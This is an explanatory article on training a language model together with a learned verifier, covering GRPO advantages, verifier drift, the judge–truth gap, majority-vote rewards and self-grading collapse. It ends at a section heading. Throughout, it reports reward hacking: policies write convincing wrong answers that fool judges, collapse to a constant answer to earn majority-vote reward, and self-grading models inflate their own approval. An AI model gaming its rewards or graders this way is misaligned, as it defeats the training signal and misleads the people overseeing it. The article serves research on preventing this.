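# Mixing problems with known answers into the joint training of a language model and its verifier

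## Policies, verifiers and problems with known answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, on its own attempts. The policy writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Known-answer problems are prompts for which a fixed program can work out the reward, for instance by comparing the result of a math solution with a stored one, or by running code against unit tests, which check whether the code returns the right output. Essays, advice and other open-ended tasks have no such program, so developers have a language model grade the answers. This grader is the verifier, usually called a judge when it scores or compares open-ended answers.

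A verifier can be trained alongside the policy. This co-training is meant to keep the verifier up to date, but it can leave the pair with no outside check to correct a bad grade. Rewards can then rise while the answers stay the same or get worse. One remedy is to keep problems with known answers in the training mix. Their effect depends on how a reward turns into an update and on whether the known answers ever reach the verifier.

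### From four answers to an update

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on an openly available math model. An older method, proximal policy optimization, compares each answer's reward with the prediction of a second network, usually about as large as the policy. GRPO doesn't need that network because it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

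Take a prompt that asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The policy writes four solutions, which end in 210, 190, 200 and 210. The stored answer is 210, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from that average, so the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is also 0.5. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. The two correct solutions get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the two wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the solutions at +1 and lowers it for those at −1. When the reward depends only on the final result, every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a faulty step in a solution that happens to reach 210 also becomes more likely.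 GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes distance from a reference copy of it, but neither changes these advantages.

The same formula gives these advantages for other sets of rewards:

| Rewards | Mean | Std | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
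| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all four rewards are equal, whether the answers are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the group's standard deviation sets the strength of the update. With k correct answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full.

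The third row of the table also shows the damage a wrong grade can do. Suppose a verifier grades the four sums and approves 190 by mistake. Training now pushes the policy towards 190 as strongly as towards 210, and the solution ending in 200 receives the whole penalty. A verifier that added an equal bonus to all four answers would not do this harm, because the average would rise by the same amount. Leniency does harm when the verifier favours some wrong answers over others, or when it is so lenient that it passes every answer.

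### Rule-based checks and learned verifiers

A rule-based check is a program that accepts or rejects an answer and doesn't change during training. For math, it extracts the final result, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the stored answer; for code, it runs the tests. It takes little compute and doesn't need a person to read each answer.

Rule-based checks can make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, points out that a program comparing strings of text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Checkers for math answers err mostly by rejecting correct work, while unit tests tend to let incorrect programs through. A policy can learn to exploit some of these errors. A rule-based check still gives a co-training run a standard that neither model's updates can change, and on well-made problems that standard is accurate.

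Checking against stored answers or tests is hard to extend because every new problem needs its own. Many requests can have neither, because several quite different answers may be good and the standard depends on who is asking and why. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives this limit as the reason for training a judge. A learned verifier takes the prompt and the answer and returns a yes, a no or a score, which serves as a learned reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier go through a checklist instead of giving one overall verdict. If a request sets three conditions, such as length, layout and wording, an answer that meets only two of them scores 2/3.

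Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the need for a learned evaluator depends on the evaluation procedure. The two kinds of reward therefore don't divide by subject matter. For example, a program can count the bullet points in a piece of advice, but a mathematical proof in ordinary prose has no stored answer to match.

Learned verifiers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi find that they tend to accept answers, with some exceptions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that superficial cues can sway them. A verifier swayed in this way can give an answer a high grade because it sounds right.

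### Why the verifier learns during the run

The simplest arrangement is to train a verifier once, freeze it, and let the policy learn from its grades. But the verifier learned to grade on one collection of answers, and the policy soon writes different ones. These may be longer or better organized, or contain subtler mistakes, than the answers in the verifier's training data. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "competence mismatch" for this problem, in which the policy keeps improving while the verifier does not.

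Optimization adds to the problem because it moves the policy towards whatever earns reward, including the kinds of wrong answer that the verifier overrates. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) describes this for image generators as a search through the blind spots of a fixed judge.

How quickly a frozen verifier becomes useless varies a good deal. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a network that had learned to predict correctness from about 560,000 checked math solutions, and used it as the only reward for some 300 further steps. The policy did as well as one that received true labels, so a frozen verifier does not always fall behind. But the case was favourable, because the network had learned from nearly the same policy on the same kind of problem. Even then, it needed a correction for its bias against long answers before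 it could serve as a reward. The result is therefore weak evidence about long runs on open-ended tasks.

Where the risk is real, the obvious response is to keep training the verifier. *DeepSeekMath* describes an early version of this approach. After a stretch of policy training, the reward model (a learned model that outputs a score) trains on new samples from the policy, together with 10% of older data so that it retains what it learned earlier. The policy then resumes training with scores from the updated reward model.

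### Two models, or one model in two roles

In one of the two co-training arrangements, the policy and the verifier are separate models with their own parameters. *RL Tango* (2025) trains them in alternating blocks of steps, starting with the policy. Updating the policy doesn't change the verifier, so during its own block the policy can raise its reward only by writing answers that the current verifier already scores highly. These answers may be better, or they may exploit a mistake in the verifier's scoring.

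In the other arrangement, one model both writes the answers and scores them. The model in *URPO* writes a group of answers to an open-ended prompt, scores the whole group in response to a new prompt, and then trains on those scores. This halves the number of large models in the run. Dash and colleagues add that the arrangement works even when no stronger judge is available.

Dash and colleagues point out a drawback of using one set of parameters both to answer and to grade. The measured reward can rise because the model answers better or because it grades more leniently, and nothing in ordinary training favors better answers.

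When a model and its judge share parameters, an update that changes how the model generates can also change how it grades. This can happen even if the grades are treated as fixed numbers during each update, so that no update directly optimizes the grading. GRPO implementations can treat grades this way, and Chen and Pan did so with their image generators. They call this change in grading rewriting the judge, as opposed to exploiting it. Using separate models prevents rewriting by this path, but a separate verifier can still grade incorrectly if its training labels are poor.

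### Drift, saturation and the judge–truth gap

Drift is a change in the verifier's grades during training that moves them away from true quality. If a verifier rejected a certain wrong proof at step 100 and accepts the same proof at step 1,000, it has drifted. A frozen verifier cannot drift in this sense, since it would grade the old proof as before, but it can go out of date as the policy's answers change. Co-training is meant to keep the verifier up to date, but it makes drift possible. The grades used in training don't reveal drift, because policy and verifier can adapt to each other while, as Yang and colleagues note, performance by independent standards stalls or declines.

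Saturation is the point at which a self-rewarding loop stops improving because the verifier no longer separates better answers from worse ones. Lu and colleagues relate one explanation from earlier work on self-rewarding models: skill at judging may lag behind skill at writing, and training then reaches a plateau. Gupta and Joshi give a formula that makes the loss of signal concrete. If a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

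J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

A verifier that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5. One that accepts 95% of both wrong and correct answers has J = 1 − 0.95 − 0.05 = 0. Its grades are high but carry no information about correctness. A policy can therefore stop improving when J reaches 0, even if it still has plenty to learn.

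The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the verifier approves minus the share that are correct, measured on known-answer problems. The term comes from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, who splits it into its two sources:

gap = (share wrong × rate of false accepts) − (share correct × rate of false rejects)

Suppose 40 answers out of 100 are correct, and the verifier with J = 0.5 grades them all. It approves 36 of the 40 correct answers and 24 of the 60 wrong ones, so its approval rate is 60%, which is 20 percentage points above the true accuracy of 40%. The formula gives the same gap, 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.20.

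False accepts raise the gap and false rejects lower it, so a verifier that wrongly approves 12 answers and wrongly rejects 12 others has a gap of zero despite making 24 mistakes. The gap also depends on the policy. If a verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the gap is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0 for a policy that gets 80 answers in 100 right, and larger for a less accurate policy. A shrinking gap may therefore reflect a better policy and an unchanged verifier. Checking whether the verifier has improved requires measuring the two error rates separately.

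### Three uses for a known answer

For the earlier prompt about the sum from 1 to 20, the program compared the four results with 210 and returned 1, 0, 0 and 1. A training run can do three things with those verdicts.

It can reward the policy with them. On that prompt the policy then learns from correct grades, whatever state the verifier is in.

Training can also use the program's judgments as labels for the verifier. The verifier reads the prompt and the four solutions, without the stored answer, and grades each solution. Training rewards it for each grade that agrees with the program. *DeepSeekMath* used rule-based judgments of this kind as training data for its reward model. Dash and colleagues keep a fixed store of gold examples for the same purpose, each an answer with a trusted label for a requirement on its checklist.

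The run can instead use the known answers only to measure the verifier. If the verifier approves three of the four solutions and two are correct, the gap between its approval rate and the share that are correct is 25 points on this prompt. Repeating this comparison over many problems throughout the run can show whether the verifier is drifting. Zhou keeps the known answers for this audit out of training. This matters because a verifier trained on a problem may grade that problem well and others badly. Using known answers for both training labels and measurement therefore requires two separate sets of problems.

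A run can adopt one of these uses without the others. For example, it can reward its policy by rule on thousands of math problems and never give the verifier a label from them. *URPO* comes close to this. Its training batches contain math and code, open-ended requests, and sets of answers with a trusted ranking. A rule-based check rewards the model for solving the math and code. The model learns to grade from the rankings, which come from human or AI preferences, and it gets a higher reward the more closely its own ordering agrees with the given one. Because the same parameters are used for answering and grading, practice at math may still change how the model grades, for better or worse, but training never checks its grades against stored math answers. If the policy and verifier are separate models, the math rewards update only the policy and don't affect how the verifier grades essays.

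## What happens when the verifier has no outside check

A training loop with no known answers and no new human labels has to get its rewards from models alone. The model can grade its own answers or reward whichever answer it gives most often, or a judge can decide whether an answer looks right without seeing a reference solution. All of these can improve the model at first, but how long the improvement lasts depends on the kind of reward, the starting model and the length of training.

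### Self-rewarding and its plateau

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's openly available Llama 2 70B grade its own answers. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The updated model wrote and graded the next batch of answers.

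GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday requests. The model won 9.94% of these comparisons before any self-rewarding, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its agreement with people about which of two answers was better also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the loop added no new grading examples. The same model served as judge and policy, so every update changed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it graded better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

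The average answer also more than doubled in length, which may account for part of the higher win rate. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with stored answers, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The drop is small, and the training prompts contained little math, but the higher win rate did not come with better answers to problems that a program can check. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but two rounds were too few to show this.

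*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by a team from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, reported the plateau in four iterations of training on the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team suspected that the judge had improved less than the policy because training rewarded good answers but never good grading.

Their remedy gave the model a third role, the meta-judge. The model graded each answer several times, and as meta-judge it compared two of these written judgments and picked the more accurate one. DPO then trained the model on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of answers. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, developed as follows:

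| Stage | Self-rewarding only | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Iteration 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Iteration 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Iteration 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Iteration 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding alone gained 4.5 points in iteration 3 but only 0.6 in iteration 4, while the version with a meta-judge gained another 4 points in the last iteration. This fits the team's suspicion that the ordinary self-rewarding judge stands still while the policy improves, but their tests of the judge give it mixed support. In one test, each judge chose the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 compared the two. GPT-4's agreement with the ordinary judge rose from 55.2% after iteration 1 to 64.4% after iteration 4, so that judge did improve on this test, and it nearly matched the 64.5% of the judge trained with a meta-judge. On pairs that GPT-4 had labeled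 in advance, the ordinary judge ended at 53.0%, barely above chance, and the judge trained with a meta-judge ended at 57.4%.

Training the judge on its own judgments also made it drift. The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63% of contests in the first iteration and 98% in the second. After two iterations, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The team measured this on answers from the original, unchanged Llama model, so the rise came entirely from the judge. With scores crowded near the maximum, the judge had less room to tell good answers from better ones. The team used pairs of judgments only in the first two iterations, but later updates still changed the judge because it shared the policy's parameters.

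*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports only a slight gain in math, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at it. But math allows a different kind of self-made reward, because a program can compare the final answers of several solutions without knowing the correct one.

### Rewarding the majority answer

When a model attempts a problem many times, the correct answer is often the most common one, so the most common answer can replace the stored answer. If four attempts at the sum of the integers from 1 to 20 end in 210, 190, 200 and 210, the most common answer is 210 and the rewards are the same as with the true answer. If they end in 190, 190, 200 and 210, the most common answer is 190, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and training pushes the policy away from the only correct solution.

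Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the majority answer for that problem. A second run checked solutions against stored answers instead. The test problems came from math competitions outside the training data.

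On two of three training sets, using the majority vote matched the best results from stored answers and roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. The third set, 17,398 mostly competition-style problems released with the DAPO system, was harder. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with stored answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with stored answers, and then collapsed. Training on one of the easier sets also led to a collapse when it continued beyond two passes through the data.

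The reward rose abruptly just as accuracy fell. By then the policy was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. The definition of the reward explains why this paid. Suppose the policy gives answer a to a prompt with probability p(a). With many samples, the most probable answer wins the vote, and a solution earns 1 whenever it ends in that answer. Therefore:

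expected reward = the largest p(a)

If the policy answers 210 with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3, the expected reward is 0.4. It rises to 1 if the policy always answers 210 or always gives the wrong answer 190, because the reward doesn't depend on correctness. A policy that answered 0 to every problem would earn the same maximum reward as one that solved them all, and answering 0 is much easier to learn when the problems are hard. Once all the answers in a group agree, training on that prompt no longer changes the policy.

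Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed a policy doing this. They trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using the majority answer out of 16 as the label. Accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Two questions at step 846 asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration and how fast a wheel slowed by friction could go. The policy's working contained the correct result for both, 68.4 grams of sugar in the first, but both solutions gave 0 as the final answer. Both earned the full reward because the vote counted only final answers and all the other solutions also gave 0. The policy could apparently still work out the correct answers.

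The outcome depended heavily on the starting model. In these experiments, only math-specialized Qwen models improved under the majority vote. The general-purpose Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at math while its reward increased.

Rewarding a model for confidence did even worse. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simple version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, so training shifts probability towards answers that are already likely. Rahman and colleagues tested a related measure, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on certain next tokens. It led to collapse in every setting they tried. Even the math-specialized model that held up under the majority vote collapsed after about 200 steps.

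A self-made reward can also take the reasoning into account. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could earn reward under a majority vote by answering 0 to every math problem. Their alternative gives a solution more reward when its intermediate steps consistently point to its own final answer rather than to the answers of other solutions. They add a bonus for less predictable steps to keep the solutions varied. Trained this way, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on the MATH-500 test set, compared with 51.8% when trained with GRPO and stored answers. That is a good result, since the same model got worse under the majority vote in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, although the training data differed. The reward still depends on the policy's own probabilities, so a policy that is consistently wrong can earn it.

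### Wrong answers that convince the judge

A judge can also read a single answer and decide whether it is correct. Zhou tested this on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, which wrote the answers and judged them without a reference solution. Zhou made the policy answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning and held its accuracy to about 21%, so that the judge would have many wrong answers it could approve.

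In each of two iterations, the policy answered 128 training questions four times. DPO then trained it on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question. On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between approval and accuracy grew from about 51 points to 73.5. Most of that gap existed before training because the judge was already far too lenient.

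The size of the gap has a simple limit. If 20 answers in 100 are correct, a judge that approves all 100 is 80 points too generous, and no judge can do worse. In general:

gap = approval rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

Zhou compared this limit with the gap after training in several settings. The limits below are calculated from accuracy before training, and accuracy hardly changed during training in the main experiment.

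| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short math answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, short math answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, math with full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

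With full reasoning the gap was only 8.6 points because few answers were wrong, but the judge still accepted more than half of those.

The approval rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient or because the answers became more convincing. Zhou does not say whether the judge used in training received the policy's updates, but in a separate test, a frozen copy of the original judge graded answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. The policy had thus learned to write more convincing wrong answers, which can explain the result without any change in the judge. The accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, and they contained arithmetic mistakes.

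Judges not used in training also accepted more wrong answers. On the full test set, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers after training, up from 48%, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of three judges as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41% to 73%.

A control experiment kept the training method and the data but rewarded answers that exactly matched the stored ones. The gap then changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the approval rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. Optimizing for the judge's approval therefore caused the gap to widen, since DPO on the same questions did not widen it by itself. The control supports using known answers to reward the policy, but because it replaced the judge entirely, it does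 not show how a mixture of the two rewards would behave. The small gain in accuracy also shows that a correct reward does not guarantee fast learning.

Zhou found that telling a judge without stored answers to solve the problem itself before grading helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. In a further test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the reward depended on whether the two answers matched. Across three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the judge could reason at length and solve 93% of the problems, so its answers were nearly as good as stored ones. On programming tasks, requiring a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to commit to a solution first made it slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

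The inflation does not occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The approval rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not change significantly in the other two. Accuracy stayed flat in all five.

### Why majority votes can work for a while

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that training on a majority vote can succeed early on, even when the vote often rewards wrong answers, because the errors on individual problems matter less than their sum. Each update combines the effects of many prompts, and at normal batch sizes a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that prompt. A single wrong label can therefore do little damage, and the outcome depends on whether the wrong labels all push the policy in the same direction.

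Suppose a share ε of B prompts has the wrong majority answer. If these errors push in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows roughly as √(εB). Correct labels push in a shared direction, so in large batches their total grows roughly as B. Using four times as many prompts therefore doubles the total error but quadruples the useful signal. If the wrong labels also share a direction, both totals grow equally fast, and a larger batch does not reduce the error relative to the signal.

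To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared updates from majority votes with updates from stored answers on five Qwen and Llama models. They measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After they corrected for the noise from using a finite sample of prompts, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model.

They also deliberately corrupted the stored labels. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the corrected cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained it, cut the cosine to 0.29. With 31% flipped by the rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. This happens because a fixed preference for short answers pushes the update the same way on every prompt. A learned verifier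 can have such preferences. The one reward model in the comparison had a cosine of 0.982, a small but measurable deviation that a larger batch would not remove.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes for 20 steps raised its accuracy on single answers to MATH-500 problems by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points gained with stored answers. Some of this gain came from correcting the model's usual answers. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 now had a correct majority, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. But when accuracy was measured on the majority of 64 answers, majority-vote training had added only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for stored answers, so most of the benefit came from making the model give its usual answer more reliably.

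The agreement between updates does not rule out a later collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after hundreds of steps, whereas Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20. Even over nine of those steps, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their theory may also explain why a collapse is so damaging once it begins. If the policy answers 0 to every question, the vote rewards the same mistake on every prompt, so the errors do not cancel out.

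### Conditions for a lasting run

Shafayat and colleagues tested whether the changing labels were the cause. They had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results and trained the policy on these fixed labels. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to the run with changing votes. Fixed labels remove the easiest shortcut, since a policy that answers 0 to everything gets no reward on a problem whose stored label is 68. Zhou's frozen judge gave no such protection because, unlike a label stored in advance, its verdict depends on what the policy writes, so the policy can learn to write wrong answers that the judge approves.

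The main experiments differ in whether the source of the reward changed along with the policy:

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Changed during training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy's own grades | Yes | Gains in both rounds |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The policy's own grades, with extra judge training | Yes | Gains in four iterations, inflated scores |
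| Shafayat and colleagues | Votes of the current policy | Yes | Early gains, collapse on harder problems |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Stored votes of the original model | No | Stable gains |
| Rahman and colleagues | Votes of the current policy | Yes | Gains only in math-specialized models |
| Wilson and colleagues | Votes of the current policy | Yes | Gains over about 20 steps |
| Zhou | A judge without reference answers | Not stated | More approval, same accuracy |

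However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model's votes, though nearly as accurate as those from the current model's votes, produced much less of the update that stored answers would give. This seems to conflict with the good final accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' run. Both results could hold if weaker updates still add up over a long run, but neither experiment tests that.

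Training only on easy problems also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the large training set, the policy kept improving through three passes without collapsing, and it reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with stored answers. They could pick these problems without knowing any solutions, by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most often.

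Very small sets were safe only because the policy stopped learning once its answers all agreed. When it trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, it soon gave the same answer on every attempt at almost every problem, and its accuracy stayed where it was.

The starting model's ability determines how good the first votes are and how much the policy gains from them. Llama-3.2-3B improved under majority votes after Rahman and colleagues trained the base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work.

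They also replaced some stored labels with the original model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in math and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models declined once half were wrong. These wrong labels never changed during training, so the result shows how much fixed error a policy can tolerate. It does not apply directly to votes that change as the policy changes.

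Finally, developers can use known answers to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the large training set, about 170 problems, and checked the policy's accuracy on them during training. They did not use these answers for rewards in this run. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on these problems as on the separate competition tests, so stopping there preserved most of the gain.

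## When one model both answers and grades: labelled examples and replay

Known answers can also be used to train a model to grade. Soft-SVeRL, developed by Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, is one of the most explicit published recipes for this. A single model writes answers and grades them. It learns to grade from gold examples, which are stored answers with trusted labels, and from replay, which here means its own recent answers, labelled by its own votes.

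Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 56,339 prompts with explicit requirements, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a set number of bullet points. The test, IFEval, has 541 prompts with the same 25 types of requirement, all of which a program can check. They could therefore reward the model with learned grades alone and still use fixed rules to measure whether its answers improved.

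### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues first ran the method without any safeguards. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this always-yes collapse, because the verifier ends up approving almost every answer on every requirement. Its grades then give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

They give two reasons why a self-grading model is prone to this. One is that the model may make the same mistakes when grading as when answering. For example, a model that miscounts words when it writes a 100-word summary may miscount them again when it checks the summary. Such a verifier can do well on a general test set and still misjudge the answers this policy tends to write.

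The other reason is that a single update can raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. Suppose half of the model's answers are good, and as verifier it approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Its average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If it learns to write good answers 80% of the time, the average rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. But the average also rises to 0.78 if the answers stay the same and the model approves 66% of the bad ones instead of 30%.

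Chen and Pan measured the two effects separately in an image generator. The generator lost 7.6 points on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, when the judge was frozen, and 9.4 points when the judge shared the generator's changing parameters. Most of the loss therefore occurred even without any change in the judge. They also had both judges rank a fixed set of good and bad images throughout training. A score of 1 means the judge always ranks the good image higher, and 0.5 is chance. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812, while the shared one fell to 0.630.

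For Command R7B, by contrast, changes in the verifier seem to have caused most of the fall to 55.1%. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier, the policy scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it had started. The frozen verifier was too weak to improve the policy, but it did not damage it. However, the run that collapsed was twice as long, so the comparison is not exact.

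### From a checklist to a reward

Before training, the language model DeepSeek-R1 turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. The checklists stay fixed during the run. At each step, the policy writes a group of eight answers to a prompt and then grades them itself. It reads the prompt, one answer and one checklist question, and replies yes or no. It does this n times for each pair of answer and question. The share of yes replies is the pass rate, and the answer passes that question if the rate is at least 0.75.

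The score s of an answer is the share of its items that pass, and the reward is:

reward = 1 if s = 1, and β × s if s < 1

The constant β sets how much an incomplete answer can earn. Dash and colleagues do not report its value. With β = 0.5, an answer that passes two items out of three would earn 0.33, and one that passes all three would earn 1.

Giving partial credit by averaging over several items reduces the noise in the reward. If the verifier's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict on the whole answer. But partial credit also rewards answers that fail a requirement, and adding more items does not remove this bias.

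Dash and colleagues compared grading single checklist items with grading whole answers, using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B as a separate verifier. When it judged single items, it accepted 87% of the satisfied ones and rejected 72% of the unsatisfied ones. When it judged whole answers, the figures were 48% and 66%. J, the share of the reward signal that remains after the verifier's errors, is therefore 0.59 with a checklist and 0.14 without one. Some of this difference arises because the standards differ, as a verifier that reads the whole answer may reject it for faults of content that the rules ignore.

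After 500 training steps, the policy trained with checklist rewards scored 84.2% on IFEval, and the one trained with overall verdicts scored 80.8%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, overall verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%. Checklists seem to help most when the verifier is weak, as it usually is when a model grades itself.

### One answer with three requirements

Take a prompt that asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris and forbids the word "travel". The policy writes three bullet points about Paris, but the last one contains "travel". The checklist has three items:

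1. Does the answer have exactly three bullet points?
2. Is each of them about Paris?
3. Does the answer avoid the word "travel"?

The verifier votes three times on each item. Suppose it correctly gives items 1 and 2 three yes votes each. The result then depends on its votes on item 3, where the right answer is no.

The votes also determine which items enter the replay store. An item with a pass rate of 0.75 or more is stored with the label "yes", and one with a pass rate of 0.375 or less is stored with the label "no". Items in between are left out because the verifier's votes were too divided. With three votes, an item is labelled "yes" if it gets three yes votes, labelled "no" if it gets one or none, and left out if it gets two.

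| Yes votes on item 3 | Pass rate | Reward for the answer | Replay label for item 3 | Approval penalty on item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 2β/3 | no (correct) | none |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 2β/3 | no (correct) | on one vote |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 2β/3 | none | on two votes |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | yes (wrong) | none |

The penalty in the last column discourages yes votes within answers that have failed at least one item. It works against hesitant approval, as in the second and third rows. In the bottom row, the verifier confidently approves a faulty answer. The policy gets the full reward, the replay store receives a false label, and the penalty does not apply because the answer counts as a success. Among the safeguards, only a gold example of a similar mistake can push the verifier toward rejecting such answers.

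More votes reduce some errors and increase others. The table below gives the probability that an item passes if each vote is an independent draw. With three votes, all three must be yes for an item to pass, but with eight votes, only six must be.

| Item | Chance that one vote is yes | Passes with 3 votes | Passes with 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, verifier fairly sure | 0.90 | 73% | 96% |
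| Failed, verifier unsure | 0.40 | 6% | 5% |
| Failed, verifier fooled | 0.95 | 86% | 99% |

Using eight votes mainly prevents correct work from failing because of one stray no vote. It makes little difference to doubtful items and makes a blind spot slightly worse.

### Training the grader and penalizing approval

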